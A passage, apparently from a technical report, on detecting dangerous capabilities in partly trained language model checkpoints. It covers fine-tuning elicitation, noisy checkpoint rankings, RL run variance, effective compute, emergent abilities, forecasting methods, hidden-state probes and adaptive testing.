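On the flat tasks, a developer who watched only base scores would have seen no progress, even though the gain from a brief round of fine-tuning grew more than fourfold over the same period. Each checkpoint had the same fine-tuning, so the difference must come from pretraining. Later checkpoints may have had more of the ability, or they may have learned it faster from the same examples. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the distinction matters little to someone who has stolen the weights.

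Sun and Dredze also write that earlier checkpoints gain more from fine-tuning than later ones. But for the flat tasks, their averages show later checkpoints gaining more up to step 505,000, with no clear trend afterwards. The averages support the paper's conclusion that pretraining past a certain point adds little to the fine-tuned score, though that plateau may be specific to a small model and short, simple tasks. Sun and Dredze didn't repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so the dip at step 738,000 may be chance.

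Fine-tuning can also hide abilities. Models that Sun and Dredze fine-tuned to choose labels scored on average 61.4% lower on writing tasks than the checkpoints did before fine-tuning, but models fine-tuned to write could still choose labels. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics lowered the average over six general tests by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it almost unchanged. A hacking test may therefore understate the ability of a checkpoint fine-tuned on biology questions, so the score from before fine-tuning is worth keeping too.

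### Rankings that change after fine-tuning

Sun and Dredze's model is tiny by current standards. *No Second Run* repeated the exercise while its much larger model was being trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. It fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on the same mixture of mathematics, science, code and instructions. The 13 checkpoints from the first 7 trillion tokens got two passes through the mixture, because early checkpoints are worse at following instructions, and the 10 later ones got one.

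The team then ranked the checkpoints within each group twice, by average base score and by average score after SFT. The rank correlation between the two orders, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.796 in the early group and 0.438 in the late one. The six checkpoints with the highest base scores in the early group ranked as follows.

| Step | Tokens seen (trillions) | Base score (rank) | Score after SFT (rank) |
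|---|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 4.1 | 60.96 (3) | 65.34 (6) |
| 138,000 | 4.6 | 60.94 (4) | 65.98 (4–5) |
| 159,000 | 5.3 | 61.41 (1) | 66.22 (3) |
| 180,000 | 6.0 | 61.31 (2) | 65.98 (4–5) |
| 195,000 | 6.5 | 60.92 (5) | 66.61 (2) |
| 210,000 | 7.0 | 60.76 (6) | 66.83 (1) |

The checkpoint at step 159,000 ranked first as a base model and third after SFT, while the one at step 210,000 went from sixth to first. From the earlier checkpoint to the later one, the base score fell by 0.65 points and the score after SFT rose by 0.61.

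These gaps are small, and the base gap is no larger than chance would produce. We can estimate the noise from how much scores vary between neighbouring checkpoints while the average is roughly flat. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that this scatter at the end of a run closely tracks the variation between runs with different starting weights or data orders. In the last long stretch of the *No Second Run* pretraining, between steps 243,000 and 345,000, the base scores of eight checkpoints had a standard deviation of about 0.25. With that much scatter, the highest and lowest of six scores would typically be about 0.6 points apart even if the model had not changed. The learning rate was constant throughout, so averaging neighbouring checkpoints would probably have removed some of this noise.

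The 0.61-point rise after SFT is not convincing by itself either. The six SFT scores scatter around a straight line by about 0.26 points, so the difference between any two of them is uncertain by about 0.36 points. The team did not repeat the SFT with other seeds, and *No Second Run* advises caution about small differences between adjacent checkpoints.

The trend is stronger evidence than the swap in rank. A straight line through the six SFT scores rises by 1.2 points, roughly four times its standard error, while the base scores show no trend. The pattern is clearer from step 243,000 to 345,000, where scores after SFT climbed from 70.54 to 72.93, with only one drop among eight checkpoints, while base scores stayed between 64.59 and 65.26. Base scores this close together are easily reordered by noise, which also helps explain the low rank correlation in the late group.

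Fine-tuning may not be the whole explanation, because the two averages come from different sets of benchmarks, 22 for the base model and 13 for the SFT model. The base set may have been less sensitive to what the model was still learning. Either way, flat base scores are poor evidence that a model has stopped improving.

### Why equal fine-tuning can misrank checkpoints

Giving every checkpoint the same short fine-tuning run seems fair, but checkpoints may differ in how fast they learn. *No Second Run* has a formula for this, which the team calls a learning curve. For most models it tested, scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of fine-tuning data:

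$$s(N) = b + k\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

$N$ is the amount of fine-tuning data used so far, and $N_0$ is the amount at the first test, where the score is $b$. The slope $k$ is the number of points the model gains each time the data grows tenfold. The team fitted the line to scores taken during fine-tuning and left out the base model's score.

In an invented case with two checkpoints, Model A scores 50 at the first test and gains 4 points per tenfold increase, while Model B scores 46 and gains 8.

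| Fine-tuning data | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $N_0$ | 50 | 46 |
| $10N_0$ | 54 | 54 |
| $100N_0$ | 58 | 62 |
| $1{,}000N_0$ | 62 | 70 |

Suppose that checkpoint A comes from the middle of a run and checkpoint B from a few weeks later. With the smallest amount of fine-tuning, A scores 50 and B scores 46, so a developer may conclude that the ability has stopped growing. With ten times as much fine-tuning data the two are level, and beyond that B leads. With a hundred times as much, which the finished model might well get, B would be 4 points ahead.

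The error can also put a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold. Solving the formula for the amount of data needed to reach a score $s^*$ gives

$$N^* = N_0 \cdot 10^{(s^*-b)/k}$$

If the threshold is 60, A needs about 316 times the initial amount of data and B only about 56 times. Someone with 100 times the initial amount could take B past the threshold but not A, even though B scored lower in the test. A single test with equal fine-tuning can't show the slope, so the developer needs at least two tests, with amounts of fine-tuning far enough apart that noise does not hide the difference in scores.

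Such crossings occur between different models. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, the new model in *No Second Run* scored 31.32 after 55 steps of fine-tuning, against 40.04 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its slope was steeper, at 8.62 points per tenfold increase in steps against 3.33. It led at every shared test from step 697 onwards and finished at 48.65 against 46.26. Extending the first scores along those slopes puts the crossing near step 2,450, more than three times later than it happened, so even a good estimate of the slope predicts only roughly when one model will overtake the other.

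That project did not compare learning curves for checkpoints of the same run, which the report leaves to future work. Checkpoints that share a recipe and most of their data may well have similar slopes. The slopes are most likely to differ between checkpoints from before and after a change in the data, such as the mid-training stage. A straight line also cannot continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%.

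A measure that predicted the final score without any fine-tuning would avoid the problem. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes one that tests how well a base model can discriminate between answers. It correctly predicted that a model with 4 billion weights would overtake an older one with 7 billion after 200 steps of RL on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. That check covered only three models, too few for a developer to rely on the measure in a safety decision.

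### How much one RL run can show

RL is the most expensive part of post-training to imitate partway through a run, and a developer will rarely try it more than once on a checkpoint. Duan's study, which compares 18 post-training runs on two 1.5-billion-weight models, is relevant to how far a developer can trust a single attempt. Eight runs started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on another model's written reasoning, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the mathematics model mentioned earlier. Most were public RL checkpoints from different groups, which used different data and algorithms. Two were Duan's own runs, in which the student model learned from a stronger one.

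Duan tested the models on up to 1,532 competition problems, usually with 256 attempts per problem before post-training and 64 after. The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts. The gain on each problem is the increase in success rate from before post-training to after.

To find out whether independent runs improved the same problems, Duan split the runs into two halves, averaged the gains in each half, and calculated the rank correlation $r$ between the averages. A standard formula turns this into the reliability of the average over all runs:

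$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Duan calls the square root of $R$ the noise ceiling, the highest correlation with the average gains that any prediction could be expected to reach. A ceiling of 0.90 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.68.

| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling, independent runs | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Share of one run's variation that other runs have in common | 28% | 36% |
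| Share due to the limited number of attempts | 5% | 7% |
| Correlation of a new run's gains with those of one existing run | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with the best indicator from the starting model | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The ceilings of about 0.9 describe an average over several runs, in which the peculiarities of each run largely cancel out. In a single run, about a third of the variation in gains is common to other runs, and well over half is specific to that run. A checkpoint that fails a particular hacking task after one round of RL might still pass it after another round with a different recipe, so an average over many tasks is more reliable than the result on any one of them.

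Much of what the runs have in common is formatting. The 36% for the mathematics model excludes the 146 problems on which the model often failed to give a final answer. With those included, the common share rises to 87%. RL runs that otherwise differed greatly all taught the model to finish its answers, so a developer can rely on this improvement.

The gains also depended heavily on the starting model. On problems that both models sometimes solved, one model's average gains correlated at only 0.25 with the other's. Two checkpoints of the same run are probably more alike than these two models, which had very different histories, but Duan did not test that. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that RL will improve the same tasks on the finished model as it did on an early checkpoint. The study also excludes every problem that the starting model never solved, so it offers no evidence on abilities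 that RL might build from nothing.

An RL run can be too short to show a gain. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), researchers gave two fine-tuned models 20 steps of RL and found no clear gain on software tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, one model solved 46.1% of the tasks at least once in eight tries before RL and 39.3% after, a drop of six tasks. They describe 20 steps as too few to measure an RL gain. A developer that stopped there and took the result as the model's limit would have a false negative.

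For a safety decision, the final score matters more than the size of the gain, and it is easier to predict. Duan found that indicators available before training accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in the two models' scores after post-training, but only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains. Final scores are easier to predict mostly because the problems a model already solves more often tend to stay that way.

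## Why scores do not rise in step with compute, and how far they can be predicted

A copy of the checkpoint gives a fair picture of what the half-trained model could do today if the developer lowers the copy's learning rate, trains it on the late data and fine-tunes it well. The copy does not show how much the rest of the run will add, and performance may not scale linearly with compute, as Anthropic remarked in 2023.

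Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token, so if the model size stays constant, compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed. Halfway through the tokens, the developer has used half the compute. Whether the model has reached half of its final ability depends on what the developer measures.

### Effective compute

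Effective compute adjusts for improvements in method, which a count of operations leaves out. If a developer's old method needed $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to reach a certain performance and a new one needs only $10^{24}$, the new model's effective compute is $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

Anthropic defined effective compute in 2023 as roughly the compute that a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning. It proposed to track this through a measure of performance, such as the loss on a test set. Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, defines a $K$-fold increase in effective compute more exactly, as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from $K$ times its training compute. To find $K$, a developer has to know how the baseline method improves with compute, then work out how much compute that method would need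 to match the new model.

The 2025 definition covers only pretrained models. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting, so a new round of testing was due once six months' worth had accumulated. It planned to use a weighted mix of datasets close to its capability thresholds, such as code and science, to track effective compute during pretraining, and it called the method an open research question. Version 3.4, from July 2026, uses a simpler calculation in an example about the pace of AI progress, multiplying a threefold increase in compute by a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a ninefold "effective scaleup". The calculation works only if someone has already measured the gain in efficiency.

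Estimates of a model's effective compute depend heavily on the performance measure used. If every baseline model scores zero on a hacking task, a new model that also scores zero could correspond to almost any amount of compute. Loss avoids this problem because it falls smoothly as compute grows, but it is only loosely related to hacking ability, so a developer that tracks effective compute through loss isn't directly measuring the danger.

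### What the remaining tokens do to the loss

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the best-known formula for how loss depends on the size of a model and its data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text isn't perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

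For a model with 70 billion weights, the second term is 0.0835 and stays there throughout training. Only the data term changes.

| Tokens | Share of 1.4 trillion | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 trillion | one quarter | 0.2405 | 2.014 |
| 0.7 trillion | one half | 0.1981 | 1.972 |
| 1.4 trillion | all | 0.1632 | 1.937 |

Training on the second quarter of the tokens lowers the loss by 0.042. Training on the second half, which takes twice as much compute, lowers it by 0.035. Per operation, the second half therefore lowers the loss about 40% as much as the second quarter. The geometric mean of the probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% at the halfway point to 14.4% at the end.

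Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to the final losses of runs whose learning-rate schedules matched their length. The entry for 0.7 trillion tokens therefore describes a model whose training was meant to end there. A checkpoint at that point in a longer run would have a higher loss because the learning rate would still be high.

That difference can distort effective compute considerably. In this example, training on all of the tokens instead of a quarter of them takes four times the compute but lowers the loss by only 0.077. In the earlier calculation with Tissue and colleagues' formula, an undecayed learning rate raised the loss of a much smaller model by about 0.04. If the increase were the same here, a checkpoint trained on all 1.4 trillion tokens would appear to have been trained on about 0.64 trillion. The loss therefore has to be accurate to the second decimal place to give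 a useful estimate of effective compute.

### How a smooth gain becomes a jump

A difference of half a percentage point in predicting the next token can matter a lot on tasks with many steps, where small errors compound, for example when an agent gets its command format wrong. If a model completes each step with probability $p$, its chance of finishing 20 steps without a mistake is $p^{20}$.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
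|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 85% adds less than 3 points to the score, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 24. A developer who tests checkpoints at 80% and 85% sees scores that stay close to zero and may conclude that the model is making no progress on the task. Measuring single steps instead would show steady growth.

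In real tasks, an agent can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it, which makes the curve less steep. The steps also usually differ in difficulty, and if the model can never do one of them, the score stays at zero however reliable the others become.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. It called the ability to do such tasks emergent. On some tasks, scores stay flat while training compute grows a hundredfold. A developer whose models are all on the flat part of the curve has no rising trend to extrapolate.

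Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the researcher's choice of metric produces the jump. Many of the affected tests give credit only when the whole answer matches exactly, or when the correct multiple-choice option gets the highest probability. This scoring discards partial progress, as in the 20-step task. They argued that the same models improve smoothly under a continuous metric, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

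In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They found that scores on some tasks stay at chance level until the loss falls below a threshold, even with continuous metrics. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same loss.

Later experiments support each side on different tests. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, still jumped when measured by the probability of the correct answer. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2025) found that a continuous score removed the jump on a test of questions in Persian, but not on MMLU or a set of arithmetic problems. So the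 choice of metric explains some jumps, but a developer can't count on a finer score to reveal every ability in advance.

The dispute also matters less for a safety decision than it may appear to. As Snell and colleagues point out, the result that matters in practice is often all-or-nothing. Someone who wants to break into a computer system needs an attack that works, and ninety per cent of one may be useless. If the metric explains the jump, the developer has a smoother quantity to watch, but the complete attack still becomes possible over a short stretch of training.

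The loss formula shows where such a threshold could fall within one run. Suppose an ability appears once the loss of the 70-billion-weight model drops below 1.96. By the formula, that takes about 0.87 trillion tokens, or 62% of the run. The model would score at chance both a quarter of the way through the run and at the halfway point, where its loss is 1.972, so two tests would give the developer no trend to extrapolate. This calculation assumes that the developer lowers the learning rate for each checkpoint before testing it.

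### Questions on which larger models first do worse

A flat average can also hide movement in opposite directions. Wu and Lo tested 56 language models of very different training compute on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. They scored each answer with a version of the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts:

$$\text{score} = -(1-p)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct option, counting only the options offered. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores $-0.5625$, and one that puts it all on the correct option scores 0. Wu and Lo then sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty and plotted each group's average score against training compute.

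On the hardest questions, scores followed a U shape, falling and then rising as compute grew. On the easiest ones, they rose, fell and rose again. Below a certain amount of compute, the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. The overall score jumped at about the point where scores on the easiest questions began to rise again. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six multiple-choice tests.

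One of the hard questions shows how a better model can do worse. It asks in which direction heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Models trained with fewer than about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations gave that option an average probability of 18%, less than any other. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the word "doesn't". Making this mistake takes some knowledge of physics, so a weaker model would guess instead, while a stronger one would take the negation into account. For the dip on easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which the error of neural networks falls, rises and falls again as they grow.

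Part of the U shape probably comes from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They graded difficulty by the scores of the models below the jump, and those same scores form the left half of the curves. The smallest models are close to guessing on everything. Slightly larger ones are more confident, but right on some questions and wrong on others, and the sorting puts the questions they get confidently wrong in the hard group. That group's score would fall at first even if the models had learned nothing about the subject. Sorting does not explain the dip on easy questions, though.

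The study also compares separate models, not checkpoints from one run. If the pattern holds within a run, a falling score on the hardest questions would be poor evidence that the finished model will do badly on them.

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method. Using only the models below the jump, they fitted one curve to the easy third of the questions and another to the hard third, extended both, averaged them, and converted the result back into ordinary accuracy. They report that this captures the later rise well on three tests. But they chose where to begin the forecast by locating the jump by eye in the results of all the models, and a developer in the middle of a run would not have the later results.

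### Forecasting a jump from weaker checkpoints

Snell and colleagues asked whether a developer could predict the jump using only models that score at chance level. Their method uses fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model begins to improve on a task at a higher loss, and so earlier in training, than the same model with only a few examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning data, the improvement begins earlier still. If a developer can measure how the starting point changes with the amount of data, they can estimate where the ability would appear with almost no fine-tuning data.

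The method has five steps:

1. Take checkpoints from a pretraining run and record the loss of each one.
2. Fine-tune separate copies of every checkpoint on the task, using different amounts of data. The smallest amounts that still produce an improvement are the most informative, often a few hundred examples.
3. Test all the copies. For each amount of data, the scores stay flat while the loss is high and begin to rise below some loss $L^*$, the point of emergence.
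4. Fit a curve that describes how $L^*$ depends on the amount of data.
5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, and read off the predicted $L^*$.

For a model with loss $L$, fine-tuned on $n$ examples, the score follows

$$\text{score} = c + g\,\max\left(L^*(n) - L,\; 0\right), \qquad L^*(n) = k\,(\log n)^{\alpha} + h$$

The first equation is a flat line at height $c$ until the loss drops below $L^*$, then a slope of steepness $g$. The second describes how the turning point moves. Snell and colleagues fitted all the constants together, giving more weight to results from small amounts of data, and calculated a range of plausible values for the prediction. When they included the scores from before fine-tuning, they allowed the flat part to sit higher for fine-tuned models, since fine-tuning teaches trivial patterns such as which answer is most common.

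An invented example shows the last two steps. Suppose the fit gives $\alpha = 1$, $k = 0.05$ and $h = 1.70$, with natural logarithms. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 examples then start to improve at a loss of about 2.13, and those fine-tuned on 500 at about 2.01. With 5 examples in a prompt, improvement is predicted to start at 1.78. If the developer's latest checkpoint has a loss of 1.95, it already benefits from fine-tuning on 500 examples, but its score on a prompted test will not start to improve until its loss has fallen by another 0.17.

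### How far ahead the forecast reaches

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an openly released family of models. They fitted the curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight model, which had not yet improved on the tasks, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tasks, the loss at which they predicted emergence was within 0.1 of the true value. They then repeated the fit without the most advanced checkpoints to find out how early they could have made the prediction.

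| Test | How far ahead the method worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

In a single run, the number of tokens grows by a factor of 4 from the quarter mark to the end, and by a factor of 2 from the halfway point. At best, then, the method would give a developer advance notice for the last three quarters of a run, and on the two weaker tests for roughly the second half. The GSM8K figure is a little high, because a later attempt with more checkpoints narrowly missed the target.

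An error within the 0.1 tolerance can also correspond to a large difference in compute. In the 70-billion-weight example above, four times the data lowered the loss by 0.077. For another family, Llama 2, Snell and colleagues equate a drop of about 0.15 with growth from 70 billion to about 325 billion weights. These losses come from different data and are only roughly comparable, but a prediction that just counts as a success could be several-fold wrong in compute, which is about as large as the lead the method provides. Many predictions were much closer than 0.1, so the typical error is smaller, but a developer that used such forecasts to set its safety buffer would need to allow for the worst ones.

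The Llama 2 figure comes from a trial on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. The largest model solved only 0.16% of them without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifted the point of emergence as it had on the easier tests. The method predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve the problems at about 325 billion weights, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta did not train a Llama 2 model that large.

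Predicting an ability is hard when the developer's current models show no sign of it, and much easier once it has begun to show. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI, which successfully predicted results across a thousandfold increase in compute for tasks on which smaller models already made measurable progress.

The method suits a test partway through a run in some ways. It needs only checkpoints the developer has already saved, and Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss responded alike to fine-tuning. The main obstacle is the change of data late in the run. When Snell and colleagues compared two OpenLLaMA series trained on different text, the point of emergence on MMLU differed even when they measured both series' loss on the same outside text. A curve fitted before the mid-training stage may therefore misplace the jump, probably putting it too late, once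 the developer adds the selected mathematics and code.

The forecast also concerns a model that gets a few examples in its prompt, whereas someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them, and the finished product will have gone through far more fine-tuning than the copies in this experiment. For security, the raw result from the second step may be more useful, because it shows directly that a checkpoint with no visible ability acquires it after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability or speeds up the learning of a new one. They also warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

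### Estimating scores from a checkpoint's internal states

More recently, researchers have tried to make testing take so little compute that a developer could do it almost continuously. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained small programs called probes to estimate whether a checkpoint will answer a question correctly, before it starts writing the answer.

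While a language model reads a question, each layer passes lists of numbers, called hidden states, to the next. The study's most successful design, the submodel probe, is a small neural network that runs alongside the model and takes in these hidden states layer by layer. After the last token of the question, it outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly. To train it, Liu and colleagues had a checkpoint answer each practice question several times, usually eight for base models, and used the share of correct answers as the target. A second design, the LoRA probe, adds small trainable adjustments to a copy of the model's weights and estimates the score with the altered copy.

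Liu and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question that the model can answer than to a randomly chosen one that it can't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They counted a question as answerable if the model got it right in at least half of its attempts.

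On a checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, taken at step 800,000, the submodel probe averaged 0.79 over six tests and the LoRA probe 0.68. A simple estimate from the model's loss on each question scored 0.58. This last figure concerns which questions a given model will get right, while Du and colleagues and Snell and colleagues related a model's average loss to its overall score, so it does not contradict their work on loss thresholds.

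The next table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues trained a probe on one checkpoint and used it on the last one.

| Probe | Trained at step | AUROC on the same checkpoint | AUROC on the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Submodel | 1,400,000 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| LoRA | 200,000 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 1,400,000 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The average score of the LoRA probe trained at step 200,000 fell from 0.6741 to 0.5683 over the six tests (the study's text gives the second figure as 0.56), little better than guessing. Liu and colleagues explain that the probe's adjustments fit one set of weights and become outdated as training changes those weights. The submodel probe held up well, including on Apertus, another open model, where a probe from step 400,000 fell from 0.78 to 0.74 by the last checkpoint.

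Liu and colleagues describe the submodel result as forecasting future checkpoints, but the probe needs the later checkpoint's hidden states as input. Developers can therefore use it to evaluate a checkpoint with little compute once that checkpoint exists, but not to predict partway through a run what the finished model will do.

A probe can also rank questions well while getting the overall score badly wrong. Liu and colleagues damaged the checkpoint from step 800,000 by adding random noise to its weights. With the stronger noise, the model's real average fell from 49.8% to 29.2%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, and its AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.76. A probe that had mostly learned which questions are hard would behave this way, because hard questions stay hard from one checkpoint to the next. The study did not test whether the probe also underestimates sudden improvements.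 If it does, it will miss the change that a safety test is meant to catch.

The Apertus results point to the same weakness. The mean squared error of the probe from step 400,000 grew from 0.080 to 0.138 by the last checkpoint. A new probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from using an old probe. A developer that compares scores with a capability threshold needs their level to be right, so it would have to retrain the probe from time to time.

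Accuracy also varied between subjects. On programming problems from HumanEval, the submodel probe reached 0.92, though with only 64 test questions. On MMLU it reached 0.67, a result that Liu and colleagues attribute to too little training data. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they gave only to fine-tuned models, most results were between 0.6 and 0.7 and a few were close to chance. GPQA is probably the closest of these tests to the expert knowledge that a biological weapons evaluation measures.

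Testing a base checkpoint took 0.05 hours with the probe and 0.78 hours without it. For a model that writes out long reasoning, testing was 232 times as fast with the probe. Preparation took 8.4 hours for the base model and almost 115 for the reasoning model, so the method saves time overall only after about ten tests.

Every task in the study has one question and one answer, so the results don't extend to agents that work through many steps. The method is also harder to apply to dangerous abilities, because a probe learns from examples of both success and failure, and before an ability has emerged every example is a failure. A probe trained on those examples would learn to predict failure on every question and would have no basis for recognising the first checkpoint that succeeds.

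## Easier tasks and more sensitive scoring

When a checkpoint fails every item of a test, the developer can't tell how close it is to succeeding. One remedy is to change the test, which Anthropic called "adjusting task difficulty" in 2023. That phrase could cover four different changes.

| Change | What the developer does | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier items | Swaps items far beyond the checkpoint for items near its level | A score that moves before the hard items do | The easy items draw on a different skill |
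| Another answer format | Puts the same question in a form closer to ordinary text | A score that depends less on missing fine-tuning | The new form favours some answers for irrelevant reasons, such as length |
| Finer scoring | Gives credit for partial progress, or for the probability of the right answer | A number that changes while the pass rate is still zero | Partial progress never turns into success |
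| Lower pass mark | Keeps the test but raises the alarm at a lower score | An earlier warning | The finished model improves by more than past models did |

### Running a simple test first

Anthropic's 2023 policy included one use of easier tasks, called "progressive difficulty". Staff might start with a simple multiple-choice test and run a thorough evaluation only if the model did very well. This saves expert time, which matters if the tests are repeated several times during a run.

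A first stage can only lose dangerous checkpoints, never find extra ones. Suppose that the simple test flags 60% of the checkpoints that are really dangerous, and that the thorough evaluation flags 90% of any dangerous checkpoints it examines. Together they catch

$$0.6 \times 0.9 = 54\%$$

of them, where the thorough evaluation alone would have caught 90%. The bar for the first stage therefore has to be low, and "high performance", the condition in Anthropic's example, is a demanding one for an unfinished model. A developer could measure the loss by running the thorough evaluation anyway on a few checkpoints that failed the simple test.

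### Matching the items to the checkpoint

Schools use a more refined way to choose items, called computerised adaptive testing, which gives a pupil an easier question after a wrong answer and a harder one after a right answer. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied this to language models during pretraining.

The method rests on item response theory, which places models and questions on one scale. The probability that a model with ability $\theta$ answers question $j$ correctly is

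$$p_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}$$

Here $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination $a_j$ is always positive and sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. A question with low discrimination hardly separates weak models from strong ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that many such questions had the wrong answer marked as correct.

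How much a question adds to the estimate of a model's ability depends on its Fisher information:

$$I_j = a_j^2\, p_j\,(1 - p_j)$$

This is largest when $p_j$ is 50%. If failure or success is almost certain, the answer adds very little. The test then runs as follows:

1. Start from a guess about the model's ability.
2. Ask the question with the highest information at that ability.
3. Update the estimate from all the answers so far.
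4. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out.

For example, an invented bank has three questions, all with discrimination 1.5 and with difficulties of −0.5, 0 and 2. Before the test, the developer assumes that ability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test begins with the middle question because its information at ability 0 is 0.56, while the hard question's is only 0.10. The checkpoint gets it wrong, and the most probable ability drops to −0.49. The easiest question is now the most informative, so the test gives it next. The checkpoint gets it right, and the most probable ability rises to −0.13.

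The formula also predicts a 4% chance of success on the hard question, which the checkpoint never saw. After only two answers, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.7, so a plausible range is 1% to 10%. Such predictions make the method attractive for safety tests, because a developer could estimate the chance of success on a dangerous task while the checkpoint still fails it nearly every time.

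Hofmann and colleagues obtained the difficulties and discriminations from public results for 102 base models on six question sets, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. They then tested the method on 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other pretraining runs. Five of these runs trained models with 2.8 to 7 billion weights, and the sixth trained one with 65 billion. In a simulated run on HellaSwag, the most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end, so no fixed selection could have suited the whole run.

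The table compares adaptive testing with earlier methods of picking a subset of questions, with the earlier method first in each cell. Rank error measures how well a model's result on one question set predicted its rank on another set that tests the same ability. Roughness is approximately the total up-and-down movement of the score between checkpoints divided by the net change over the run. Steadiness is the rank correlation between the score and training progress.

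| Questions per set | Rank error (lower is better) | Roughness (lower is better) | Steadiness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 / 10.1 | 28.3 / 10.7 | 0.48 / 0.76 |
| 50 | 15.2 / 8.8 | 19.1 / 6.5 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
| 100 | 9.8 / 8.7 | 30.5 / 6.1 | 0.69 / 0.85 |
| 143 | 8.7 / 8.6 | 17.9 / 5.5 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| 460 | 15.9 / 14.0 | 10.0 / 2.8 | 0.88 / 0.97 |

Adaptive testing had lower rank error and much smoother curves in every row. It reduced rank error by amounts ranging from almost nothing at 143 questions to 6.2 at 1,848, where the error fell from 14.5 to 8.3. The rows don't all use the same earlier method, so these figures don't show how the benefit depends on the number of questions. On MMLU, adaptive testing beat random selection on both rank error and roughness with a fiftieth of the questions. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better rankings to the ability scale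 and the smoother curves to the choice of questions.

Applying this to dangerous capabilities would be difficult. The fit needs results from many models, including some that succeed. If every available model fails a task, the fit shows only that the task is too hard for all of them, and the prediction for that task is a guess. The formula also holds only if the chance of success always rises with ability, which isn't true of Wu and Lo's hardest MMLU questions, where scores first fall as models get larger. Because the formula gives each model a single number, it works only where all the questions measure one ability. Hofmann and colleagues fitted each question set separately, after a single scale for all six gave worse results.

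### The same question in another format

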